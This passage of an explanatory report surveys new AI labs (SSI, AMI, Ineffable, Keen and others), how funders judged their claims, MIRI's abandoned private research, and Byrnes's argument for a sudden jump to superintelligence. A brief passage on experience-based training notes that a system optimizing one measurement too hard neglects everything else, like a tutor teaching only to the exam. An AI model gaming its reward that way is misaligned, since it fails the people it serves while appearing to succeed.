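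Sutskever was willing to discuss one ingredient, the *value function*, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a queen knows something went wrong without finishing the game. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's learn only from the grade on a finished answer. With a good value function, a model could learn that an approach was unpromising as soon as it abandoned that approach. The value function can't be the whole secret, because DeepMind's Atari player already relied on one, and Sutskever thinks that anything a value function makes possible can also be done without one, only more slowly.

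It is also unclear how far SSI has moved from deep learning. Sutskever told Patel that SSI has "a different technical approach", but when Patel said that value functions might be hard to learn, Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". SSI is also moving to a much larger GPU cluster. Its approach is therefore most likely still within deep learning, though SSI has not confirmed this.

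#### Money and computing power

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025. That summer Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, and Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that nobody else from SSI had gone with Gross.

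On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and giving it access to its newest chips, which would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The companies did not disclose the terms, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the investment at $5 billion. Together with earlier rounds, that would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion, although SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion.

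NVIDIA's investment is the nearest thing to an outside check on SSI's work, because NVIDIA says it invested after getting "rare access" to the company's research. But NVIDIA did not say what it saw, and it is hardly independent, since it sells the chips that SSI will use. SiliconANGLE reported that NVIDIA had credited SSI with significant research milestones, though the joint announcement does not name any.

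In the 2025 interview Sutskever argued that SSI already had enough computing power to prove its ideas. He said that larger companies use much of theirs to serve customers, and that important discoveries have often started small. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total by then. By July 2026 Sutskever was saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". His statement is consistent with encouraging results from small experiments, but SSI has not published any.

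#### A launch that never came

In the summer of 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that the company would release a model in August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model would update its own weights while reading a document, to remember what it had read. An ordinary LLM holds a new document only in temporary working memory, and its weights stay the same. No model appeared in August, or after further rumors in October. As of November 26, SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026).

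The date came from an investor, so SSI did not miss a deadline of its own. Sutskever's only public estimate is that an AI able to learn as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He has also become less committed to releasing nothing before superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "maybe" and said that people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

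FutureSearch gives SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, down from 38% in August, and a 40% chance of having shown nothing by the end of 2028. These figures are one forecaster's judgment. Its forecast page dates the Patel interview to July 2026, eight months after it took place, which makes Sutskever's change of mind look more recent than it is.

SSI's long silence is, by itself, weak evidence about its chances. DeepMind took 40 months to go from its first public talk to its Atari paper, and SSI will not be 40 months old until October 2027. Sutskever also has an understandable motive for secrecy. He expects that once one company releases a better learner, the others will know that something different is possible and start working out how it was done, much as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. SSI's claim remains a *bare claim* and *unresolved*.

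### Advanced Machine Intelligence

LeCun has been far more open about his method. He left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. It is building *world models*, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun explained the decision at a conference that July and called LLMs a dead end.

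His method is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). It predicts a compressed description of what comes next, instead of every pixel or word:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns what the system has seen into a list of numbers, the *embedding*.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and any planned action, and predicts the embedding of what comes next.
3. An encoder converts what actually came next into an embedding as well.
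4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted and actual embeddings closer together.

In symbols, the error is

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*′(*y*)‖,

where *x* is what the system has seen, *a* is the action, *y* is what came next, *E* and *E*′ are the encoders and *P* is the predictor.

A video of a car passing a tree shows why this might help. Suppose that 10,000 pixels of leaves flicker at random between 0 (dark) and 1 (light). The best a system that predicts pixels can do is guess 0.5 for each one. Every guess is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 per pixel and 2,500 in total, however long the system trains. If the car covers 400 pixels, predicting it in entirely the wrong place adds at most 800. Most of the error therefore comes from the unpredictable leaves. An embedding can leave out the flicker and keep the car's position.

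The system could make perfect predictions without learning anything if its encoder gave every image the same embedding. Researchers call this *collapse*. One remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, so that the two can't easily collapse together. Another, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed in November 2025, penalizes embeddings that aren't spread evenly in all directions.

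#### Tests on robots

The most informative test so far is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta published in June 2025 with its code and weights. The group trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. For each task, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and makes the one whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. It then takes a new camera image and repeats the process.

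V-JEPA 2 controlled robots in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The robots picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video, took about four minutes and never completed the task. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every visual detail is wasteful, at least for controlling a robot.

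The test was small, however, with about ten attempts per task in each laboratory. V-JEPA 2 also received pictures of intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup, so people had done part of the planning. Moving a cup is also far simpler than what general AI would have to do. In March 2026 LeCun and academic colleagues published LeWorldModel, a much smaller system that learns directly from pixels and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. That makes the method easier for outsiders to test, but the system's tasks are also simple.

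#### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time.

Reasoning models have weakened this argument considerably, because they can recover from mistakes. DeepSeek's model learned to stop and reconsider, and OpenAI's models have since written long mathematical proofs that passed Lean's checks. The formula also assumes that any unexpected token makes the answer wrong, when there are usually many ways to write a correct answer.

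A second argument, from LeCun, is that text alone is too poor a source of data for human-level AI. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some two million nerve fibers each carrying roughly one byte per second from the eyes. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, similar to all the text used to train a large LLM. But neighboring frames of video are nearly identical, so a byte of vision carries much less new information than a byte of text, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason. The argument is more persuasive for robotics than for mathematics.

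AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned at the launch that the company was starting with basic research and would not have a product within months. In October, LeCun was still discussing his plans for the company in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. AMI's method is public at small scale, but its larger claim is *unresolved*.

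### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and the company raised a reported $1.1 billion in its first round in 2026. Silver wants to build a system that discovers knowledge from its own experience. He and Rich Sutton argued for this approach in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, on the grounds that an AI trained to imitate people can't go far beyond what people already know.

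Silver's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which his team at DeepMind published in 2017. It learned Go without seeing any human games:

1. A neural network looks at the board, gives a probability for each move, and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, which produces better move probabilities than the network's first impression.
3. The system plays a whole game against itself this way.
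4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the final result.

The error that training reduces, leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where *z* is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's probability for each move and *p* is the network's. If the network estimates 0.2 in a game it goes on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is smallest when the network agrees with the search. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a better player to imitate. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

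Go has exact rules and a clear winner, but most real-world tasks don't, so Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. A system that optimizes one measurement too hard may neglect everything else, as when a tutor teaches only to the exam. They suggest letting user feedback adjust which measurements count.

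A harder problem is getting such a system started. AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent at its own level, so it won about half its games from the beginning. A system that begins with random actions in a laboratory or an office could get stuck, as DeepMind's Pong player nearly did, whereas an LLM starts with what it learned from human text. Even AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton cite as an example of learning from experience, started with about 100,000 human-written proofs before it produced 100 million of its own. So the evidence outside games supports adding experience to human data more than it supports doing without human data.

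Ineffable had released no model or paper when it raised its money. Its general direction is public, but the company has not explained how it would solve either of these problems. Its claim is *unresolved*, and it set no public deadline.

### Keen Technologies

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million from investors, about 1/400 of what SSI has raised. Sutton joined him a year later. They are working on *continual learning*, in which a system keeps learning from its experience, without a separate training stage.

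Neural networks do this badly for two reasons. The first is forgetting. A network that learns Pong and then Breakout uses the same weights for both, so practicing the second game overwrites much of what it knew about the first. Developers usually avoid this by mixing all the training data together, which a system learning from experience as it happens can't do.

The second reason is that networks can lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as poor as a network with no hidden layers. When the team kept resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to new random weights, the network went on learning. This fix changes deep learning's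 standard training algorithm but leaves the rest of the method in place.

Carmack presented Keen's own experiments in May 2025 and published his slides and notes. In one experiment, a program plays a real Atari console, using a camera to see the game and motors to move the joystick. Most researchers use a simulated console that pauses until the program decides, but the real one keeps running. At 60 frames per second, a delay of a fifth of a second means 12 frames pass between seeing the ball and moving the bat. Learning methods that do well in simulation handle this delay poorly. Carmack also proposed a test in which a program learns several games one after another and then returns to the first, so that its score would show any forgetting.

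These experiments mostly demonstrate problems that Keen hopes to solve, but they are public, and other researchers can try the same tests. Carmack and Sutton have called 2030 a realistic date for a first demonstration of general AI. That date has not passed, so the claim is *unresolved*.

### Other companies

The five other companies below have made related bets. World Labs has the narrowest claim, since its founder, Fei-Fei Li, presents spatial understanding as a missing part of general AI, not a complete route to it.

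| Company | Stated bet | Disclosure | Money raised | Checkable results |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Adaption Labs | Models that adapt to new tasks cheaply and continuously | Results only | $50 million | Tools for improving data and adapting models, with scores from the company |
| NeoCognition | Agents that teach themselves to become specialists | Bare claim | $40 million | None at its launch in April 2026 |
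| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from far less data | Bare claim | $180 million | None at its launch in January 2026 |
| World Labs | Models of three-dimensional space | Results only | About $1.2 billion | Marble, a public tool that turns text or pictures into 3D scenes |
| Liquid AI | Efficient networks, first inspired by a worm's nervous system | Small-scale method | About $290 million | LFM2, a family of small models that anyone can download |

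Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, co-founded Adaption Labs. She has criticized the industry's reliance on ever-larger models, and her company wants models to keep adjusting as people use them, partly without the heavy computation of ordinary training. NeoCognition, founded by the Ohio State University researcher Yu Su, similarly wants agents to learn how a particular workplace operates, as a new employee would. Su's group had earlier published widely used tests of agents that operate websites, so the company at least has a record of measuring such systems in public.

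Liquid AI, founded in 2023, changed its design considerably on the way to a product. Its founders had studied networks whose units follow equations loosely based on the nerve cells of a tiny roundworm. For LFM2, the company tried many designs on phone and laptop processors and kept what ran best. The smaller models have ten blocks that combine neighboring tokens and six blocks of ordinary attention. LFM2 is therefore a hybrid of attention and layers that need less computation, a combination that larger developers have also adopted.

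### How many of these bets leave deep learning?

Judging by what they have disclosed, none of the nine companies has clearly left it. The laboratories that come closest to doing so are ones like Symbolica, with its untested categorical architecture, and Unconventional AI, with its oscillators. Most of the nine are changing one of three things about neural networks:

- **What the network learns from.** AMI replaces the prediction of pixels or words with the prediction of embeddings. Ineffable replaces human examples with rewards. World Labs trains on three-dimensional scenes.
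- **When it learns.** Keen, Adaption Labs and NeoCognition want learning to continue after the main training run. If the speculation about SSI is right, it does too.
- **How it is built.** Liquid AI changed the layers.

These changes could still matter a great deal. A network that kept learning while in use would fill the gap in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. Learning from much less data, as Flapping Airplanes aims to do, would also be valuable, although the company has not said which part of the method it would change. But rivals could probably copy a successful idea quickly, as they did with o1.

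### What would settle the claims

All nine claims about general AI are unresolved. Outsiders could judge AMI first, because they already have its method. They could train a JEPA and a video generator of the same size on the same data, then compare them on robot tasks with many steps, without giving either model pictures of the intermediate stages. If the JEPA's advantage grew with more compute, LeCun would have much stronger evidence than he has now.

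Keen could run the test that Carmack proposed and report how much of the first game its program retains. Ineffable would need to show a system that starts without human data and becomes good at something with no built-in score. SSI could let independent researchers give its system an unfamiliar subject and measure how many examples it needs compared with a person and an ordinary LLM. That would test Sutskever's central claim directly without requiring SSI to reveal how the system learns.

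## How have funders and buyers judged such claims?

Funders have mostly judged the people who make these claims, because they could seldom examine the method. Venture investors expect most of their bets to fail, so even a very large investment is weak evidence that a claim is true. Buyers could learn more by testing a system before buying it, but some kept the staff and dropped the method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, searched in private for an alternative to the foundations of deep learning. Its donors found out that the work had largely failed only when MIRI told them.

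### What venture investors could see

Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts more than 40 new research-led laboratories that have raised $40 billion, about $15 billion of it for groups pursuing general intelligence. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at $32 billion when it had no public roadmap. According to Radical, investors based their decisions on the team, its goal and "how much capital was willing to follow". The last criterion is partly circular, since each investor is counting on the others. It is still sensible to consider, because a laboratory that can't raise more money can't train a large model, but it doesn't show whether the method works.

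Investors give the most weight to founders' records. More than 40 founders of the new companies came from DeepMind, more than from the other three leading developers combined. Investors also cite OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier, but both did so by scaling up deep learning, so they are not precedents for a new paradigm.

In *The Neolab Wild West* (2026), Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, who work with the venture firm NEA, describe multibillion-dollar funding rounds for companies with no revenue, no product and sometimes no model. They warn that investors may wait five to seven years for any commercial sign of success. They think investors in the largest laboratories are betting on scale plus "a breakthrough no one has seen".

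Both firms own stakes in the field, including in World Labs, and both use these articles to invite founders to contact them, so they have a reason to make the new laboratories look important. Their admissions about how little the companies had to show are more credible because such admissions don't help the sales pitch.

Thinking Machines Lab isn't known for claiming a new paradigm, but its fundraising shows how much investors will rely on a founder's reputation. The lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised money without telling prospective investors what it was working on, according to Future Nexus. Its pitch included no product or financial plan.

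A valuation based on a company's staff can fall when they leave. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that in January 2026 Murati told the staff she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the technology chief. Two more researchers quit during the meeting, and the departures put a planned funding round in doubt, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. No experiment had failed. By June the company had raised $2 billion and shipped one product, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*.

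Some investors do see private work, as NVIDIA did before it invested in SSI. But NVIDIA needs less confidence in a method than other investors do. By Radical's estimate, a new laboratory typically spends well over half its money on computing, so a chipmaker can expect to recover part of its investment through sales.

### Why a high price can reflect a low chance

Investors put $1.03 billion into Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment and about $4.5 billion after it, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). If success would make the company worth $500 billion, which is in the range of the leading developers' valuations, and failure would make it worthless, investors would break even with a 0.9% chance of success (4.5/500).

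Two adjustments raise that figure. A company that needs more money sells new shares, which shrinks the earlier investors' stake (*dilution*). Investors also want a return for every year they wait. The break-even chance becomes

*p* = *V* (1 + *r*)^*t* / (*k* *S*),

where *V* is the company's price today, *S* is its value if it succeeds, *k* is the fraction of their stake that investors keep, *r* is the yearly return they require and *t* is the number of years until success. The table applies this to AMI and to SSI at $32 billion.

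| Assumptions | AMI, success worth $500 billion | SSI, success worth $500 billion | SSI, success worth $5 trillion |
|--|--|--|--|
| No dilution or delay | 0.9% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Later rounds halve the stake | 1.8% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Halved stake, a ten-year wait and a 15% yearly return | 7.3% | 52% | 5.2% |

Investors could thus have paid the same price for SSI whether they thought its chance of success was about 1 in 150 or about 1 in 2. Outsiders can't infer that chance from the price unless they also know how large a payoff the investors imagine and how long they expect to wait for it.

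Investors in a failed start-up usually recover some money, which further lowers the chance of success they need to break even. They commonly hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid first in a sale. If AMI's new investors had such shares and the company failed but sold for $500 million, they would recover nearly half of their $1.03 billion. Assuming no dilution or delay, their break-even chance would fall from 0.9% to about 0.5%.

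Investors also spread their money across many companies. Radical expects most of the new laboratories to fall short of the leading developers, but thinks a single success could pay for all the other bets. Suppose investors' $40 billion bought a quarter of each of 40 companies. If one company became worth $500 billion, their share would be worth $125 billion, so they would triple their money even if the other 39 became worthless. An investor could therefore still buy after accepting the poor record of the 62 earlier alternatives to deep learning as a fair guide, which by Laplace's rule gives each company about a 1.6% chance of success.

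A private company's valuation also leaves out the views of people who declined to invest. Those who think its claims are nonsense can't easily bet against it, so the most optimistic investors tend to set the price.

### What a purchase confirms

A buyer has more reason than an investor to check whether a method works, because the buyer may have to use it. But buyers also pay for a company's staff. The table compares four sales.

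| Company sold | Buyer | Raised before the sale | Price | The method afterward |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company | Google, 2012–13 | None known | $44 million | Widely used, but already public |
| DeepMind | Google, 2014 | At least $2.3 million | $600–650 million | Developed further and published |
| Geometric Intelligence | Uber, 2016 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Did not reappear |
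| Vicarious | Alphabet's Intrinsic, 2022 | About $250 million | Undisclosed | Not mentioned in the sale announcement |

Only the DeepMind sale did much to confirm a method that had begun as an undisclosed claim. Google had seen the Atari player work before the sale and kept developing the approach afterward. Hinton's method was already public, so it didn't need Google's confirmation. Uber kept private whatever it learned about Geometric Intelligence's method. Vicarious's sale price isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether investors recovered their $250 million.

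Radical treats an *acquihire* (buying a company mainly to hire its staff), or a sale to a company in a particular industry, as the middle outcome for a new laboratory, between reaching the frontier and closing down. It warns that some deals limit what investors receive. A large company's purchase of a secretive laboratory would therefore be close to what investors already expect if the laboratory's main idea fails.

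Buyers give clearer verdicts on narrower products. In May 2026 the business-software company SAP committed more than €1 billion to its acquisition of Prior Labs, which makes AI models for data in tables. SAP could compare Prior Labs' work with that of its own AI group. Prior Labs had also released versions of its model, TabPFN, that anyone could run on their own data. TabPFN is a transformer, and neither company presented it as a route to general AI. Joshi and colleagues observe that large companies want "specific capability, not general intelligence" from such purchases.

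A customer can judge a company's technology in a similar way without buying the company. OpenAI risked almost nothing by signing a nonbinding letter to buy Rain AI's chips, so the letter was poor evidence for Rain's technology, though it may have looked like an endorsement. The real test was the pilot that had to succeed before any purchase, and no purchase followed.

### Milestones and prizes

Government programs often pay in stages. DARPA set technical targets for each phase of the program that produced IBM's TrueNorth chip, and the US Commerce Department's proposed support for Extropic depends on milestones. This protects the funder if a project can't build what it promised. It does less to test the larger claim, because a milestone measures only what its designers specified. IBM delivered a chip with a million neurons, but the neuron count turned out to be weak evidence about general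 AI.

Outside review can address the larger claim, but it has to come early. The European Union chose the Human Brain Project two years before a committee reported that it had been oversold, and that review came only after scientists had protested.

Prizes pay only after a result, so the funder doesn't have to guess which team is right. In the ARC Prize competition, teams submit programs that run on hidden puzzles, and they must publish their solutions to collect the money. In 2024, MindsAI scored highest, with 55.5%, but chose not to publish and gave up its claim to the prize. First place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% and released their code.

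Both teams used neural networks that trained further on each puzzle's examples, so the public got a method close to the one MindsAI withheld. But the first prize was only $25,000, which gives a company hoping for a valuation in the billions little reason to reveal a secret. Prizes also can't fund the research beforehand, so they are a poor fit for ideas that need expensive experiments.

### MIRI's private research

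MIRI studies how to make a future general AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Its *2018 Update* (2018) outlines new lines of research it began in 2017. One aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to replace gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's weights. MIRI expected systems built on anything like current methods to be too opaque to control. It wanted a replacement that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but be transparent from the start.

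MIRI made a more modest claim than Vicarious or VERSES. It did not promise to build general AI itself, or to beat deep learning on speed or efficiency. It called the work "blue sky" research and said its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon. But it was looking for a basis for general AI outside deep learning, and it gave outsiders almost no technical detail beyond its use of the programming language Haskell and a branch of logic called type theory.

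In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless its staff decided to release them. MIRI said that explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and that researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody outside would hear them. Its main safety reason was that a discovery about controlling AI might also help others build more powerful AI.

MIRI used two comparisons to explain why it couldn't tell in advance whether a discovery would be safe to publish. *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. This makes errors visible but doesn't make computers faster, so an AI discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the development of machine learning. A discovery like that could speed up the technology MIRI feared, and its consequences might take years to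 appear.

In the update, MIRI acknowledged that outside scientists would give less feedback, recruits would be harder to attract and assess, and prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. It expected to face most of these drawbacks in full. It also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

#### What donors could assess

A year later, MIRI (2019) asked the public for $1 million. Its director, Nate Soares, reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he expected exciting results "reasonably soon". His evidence was that he felt less confused each week. To illustrate this kind of progress, he described noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Donors could also see that the research team was growing to 20 people and read papers from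 MIRI's other projects, which MIRI warned were not representative of its work as a whole.

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120, compared with $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that several donors said they disagreed with MIRI's secrecy or lacked the information to compare it with other causes. The review also lists other possible reasons for the fall, including a lower price for the cryptocurrency ether, changes in tax law and a lack of gifts above $100,000. MIRI did not know how much each had contributed, so the fall can't be used to measure donors' distrust.

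The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, increased its support over the same years:

| Year | Open Philanthropy's grant | What the decision rested on |
|--|--|--|
| 2016 | $500,000 | MIRI's early work on the problem, despite doubts about its research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | An expert's review of a published result |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | A committee's averaged votes |
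| 2020 | $7.70 million | The same committee |

Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) that its advisers agreed MIRI's published line of research was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The funder also had trouble judging the quality of the technical work. In its 2017 grant page, also titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it explained that a very positive review by an outstanding machine-learning researcher had changed its mind.

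The reviewer had read MIRI's paper on *logical induction*, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For example, a reasoner that hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi should give it about a 10% chance of being a 7. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained skeptical, but the review persuaded the funder, using the same reasoning as venture investors, that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

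The public explanations of the later grants include no comparable review of the private work. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw much the same pros and cons for the 2019 grant as before, and it wrote nearly the same about the $7.7 million grant in 2020. A committee of staff and trusted advisers set both amounts. Its members read materials that the organizations submitted, discussed them, voted on how to divide a budget and averaged the votes. Averaging reduces the influence of any one member's quirks but can't supply information that no member has.

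Open Philanthropy admitted in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it had vetted these grantees less thoroughly than it wanted, and that individual donors sometimes assumed it had investigated more deeply than it had. At least one other grant-maker relied on its judgment. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists Open Philanthropy's support among the reasons for recommending $50,000 for MIRI. The other reasons were the logical induction result, the staff's competence, and their integrity in working on the problem before it brought money or status, all of which concerned MIRI's past or its people. Several funders can thus appear to confirm one another when none of them has checked the research in question.

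#### The admission

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or moved to different projects. That year MIRI received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million.

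MIRI deserves credit for telling donors plainly that its secret research was progressing slowly, about three years after the work began and in an update that made no formal fundraising appeal. Few of the companies in this history have been as direct. The update also supports the view that MIRI had honest reasons for secrecy, since a group hiding an empty project could have kept reporting steady progress.

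The case is less reassuring about researchers' ability to judge their own progress. Soares reported steady progress in December 2019, apparently in good faith, and gave up on the project within 12 months. Sincere researchers with no outside critics can mistake growing clarity about their own ideas for progress on the problem. Because the work remained private, outsiders could not tell which of Soares's three explanations for the failure was right, or avoid repeating the same mistake.

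A review like the one in 2017 might have helped donors judge the private work. MIRI could have let one or two trusted experts read it and report whether it was promising, without revealing its content. Early theoretical work is hard to judge even for people who can read it, but a review would have given donors some evidence about the research they were paying for.

### Which signals separated good claims from bad?

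Seven undisclosed claims have progressed far enough to compare. DeepMind's and OpenAI's have proved correct, but those of Vicarious, Geometric Intelligence, Rain AI, VERSES and MIRI have not. MIRI's claim counts as *abandoned*, although some of its staff kept trying to save parts of the work.

All seven had prominent founders, scientists or backers, so reputation did not distinguish the two groups. Peter Thiel supported DeepMind, Vicarious and MIRI. Early funding did not distinguish them either, since DeepMind began with much less money than Vicarious raised in a single early round. Both groups were also confident.

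DeepMind's Atari player and OpenAI's o1 differed most clearly from the other five cases by performing well across a range of tasks that outsiders had chosen. Vicarious and VERSES had tried too few tasks, and the other three offered no such results.

This signal came too late to help the first investors, such as DeepMind's backers in 2010, although Google could use it in 2013. The comparison also includes only two successes, both within deep learning, and its cases were picked after their outcomes were mostly known. If SSI succeeded after years of silence, one of the three successes would have lacked the signal until the end.

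## Could an unknown paradigm bring a sudden jump?

An unknown paradigm could bring a sudden jump, and past failed claims do little to rule it out. The most detailed argument for a jump starts from the human brain. Its weakest step is assuming that a new method would go from useless to superhuman with almost nothing in between. The announcement of a new paradigm is poor evidence that a jump is near, and a group with a real discovery might not announce it.

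### The argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a small group to build superintelligence with a new paradigm and almost no warning. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. His argument, in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), has five steps:

1. **LLMs lack something.** People can start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never do this on their own, whatever developers add to them.
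2. **The brain is proof that a better algorithm exists.** The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and, in his view, learns nearly everything from scratch. The same design that served people on the African savannah later produced science and rockets.
3. **The algorithm may be fairly simple.** The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
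4. **It would need little computing power.** Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough.
5. **Once it worked at all, it would soon be superhuman.** He puts the remaining work at perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, has millions of person-years crossing the same gap.

The genome supports the third step less than it seems to. Its roughly three billion letters hold less than 800 megabytes of information, which limits the length of the brain's design. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that design, so a short algorithm can still be very hard to discover.

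The last step depends on how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs imitate human text, so they become useful early, but Byrnes thinks existing human knowledge limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work its own way up to human understanding, and any obstacle that could stop it above that level would probably have stopped it earlier. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it. Developers could then run the system faster, enlarge it, make copies that share what they learn, and draw on some 100,000 papers about details of the brain.

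Byrnes therefore expects the change to take at most two years, and possibly only a single training run. Until then, the method would look like a minor research field with a few niche uses. This makes his forecast hard to test against the history of brain-inspired companies, because he would expect modest results like those of Numenta and AXIOM from either a dead end or the right idea shortly before it worked.

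### Would a weaker version come first?

Byrnes attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano the common objection that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Christiano expects gradual change. In the definition Byrnes quotes, this means that world output will double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases and Bitcoin are poor comparisons because nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for them.

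A commenter on Byrnes's essay made a stronger version of the objection. The commenter argued that before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have a worse one and will combine it with LLMs or run it on a huge cluster to get results sooner. On this view, a system that automates much of AI research would appear more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers did something similar on a smaller scale when they mixed Mamba's layers with ordinary attention.

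The commenter also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Judging by AlphaGo Zero's training, moving from a skilled player to one far above any human takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. For general AI, the commenter expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held throughout, the whole climb of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

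Developers might quickly find even 40,000 times as much compute. If the first version ran on one GPU, they would need a cluster of 40,000, which the largest AI companies already have. But if the first version filled a large data center, further progress would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips. Byrnes asks what bottleneck could let a system do impressive work and still keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. The first version's inefficiency could plausibly be that bottleneck, and he has no strong evidence against it.

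### Is the brain so different from current networks?

Byrnes's argument depends on the cortex learning in a way that engineers have not yet discovered. Some researchers doubt this and think deep learning has already captured much of what the cortex does. The similar performance of transformers, RWKV and Mamba is consistent with their view but doesn't prove it. Others think that what deep learning lacks is in deeper brain areas that handle rewards and drives, in which case general AI might be an LLM with additions.

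Byrnes points out that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that simulations based on them are toy models. This is good evidence that nobody understands the cortex, but weaker evidence that its algorithm is unlike deep learning, because nobody can be sure of that without knowing how the cortex works.

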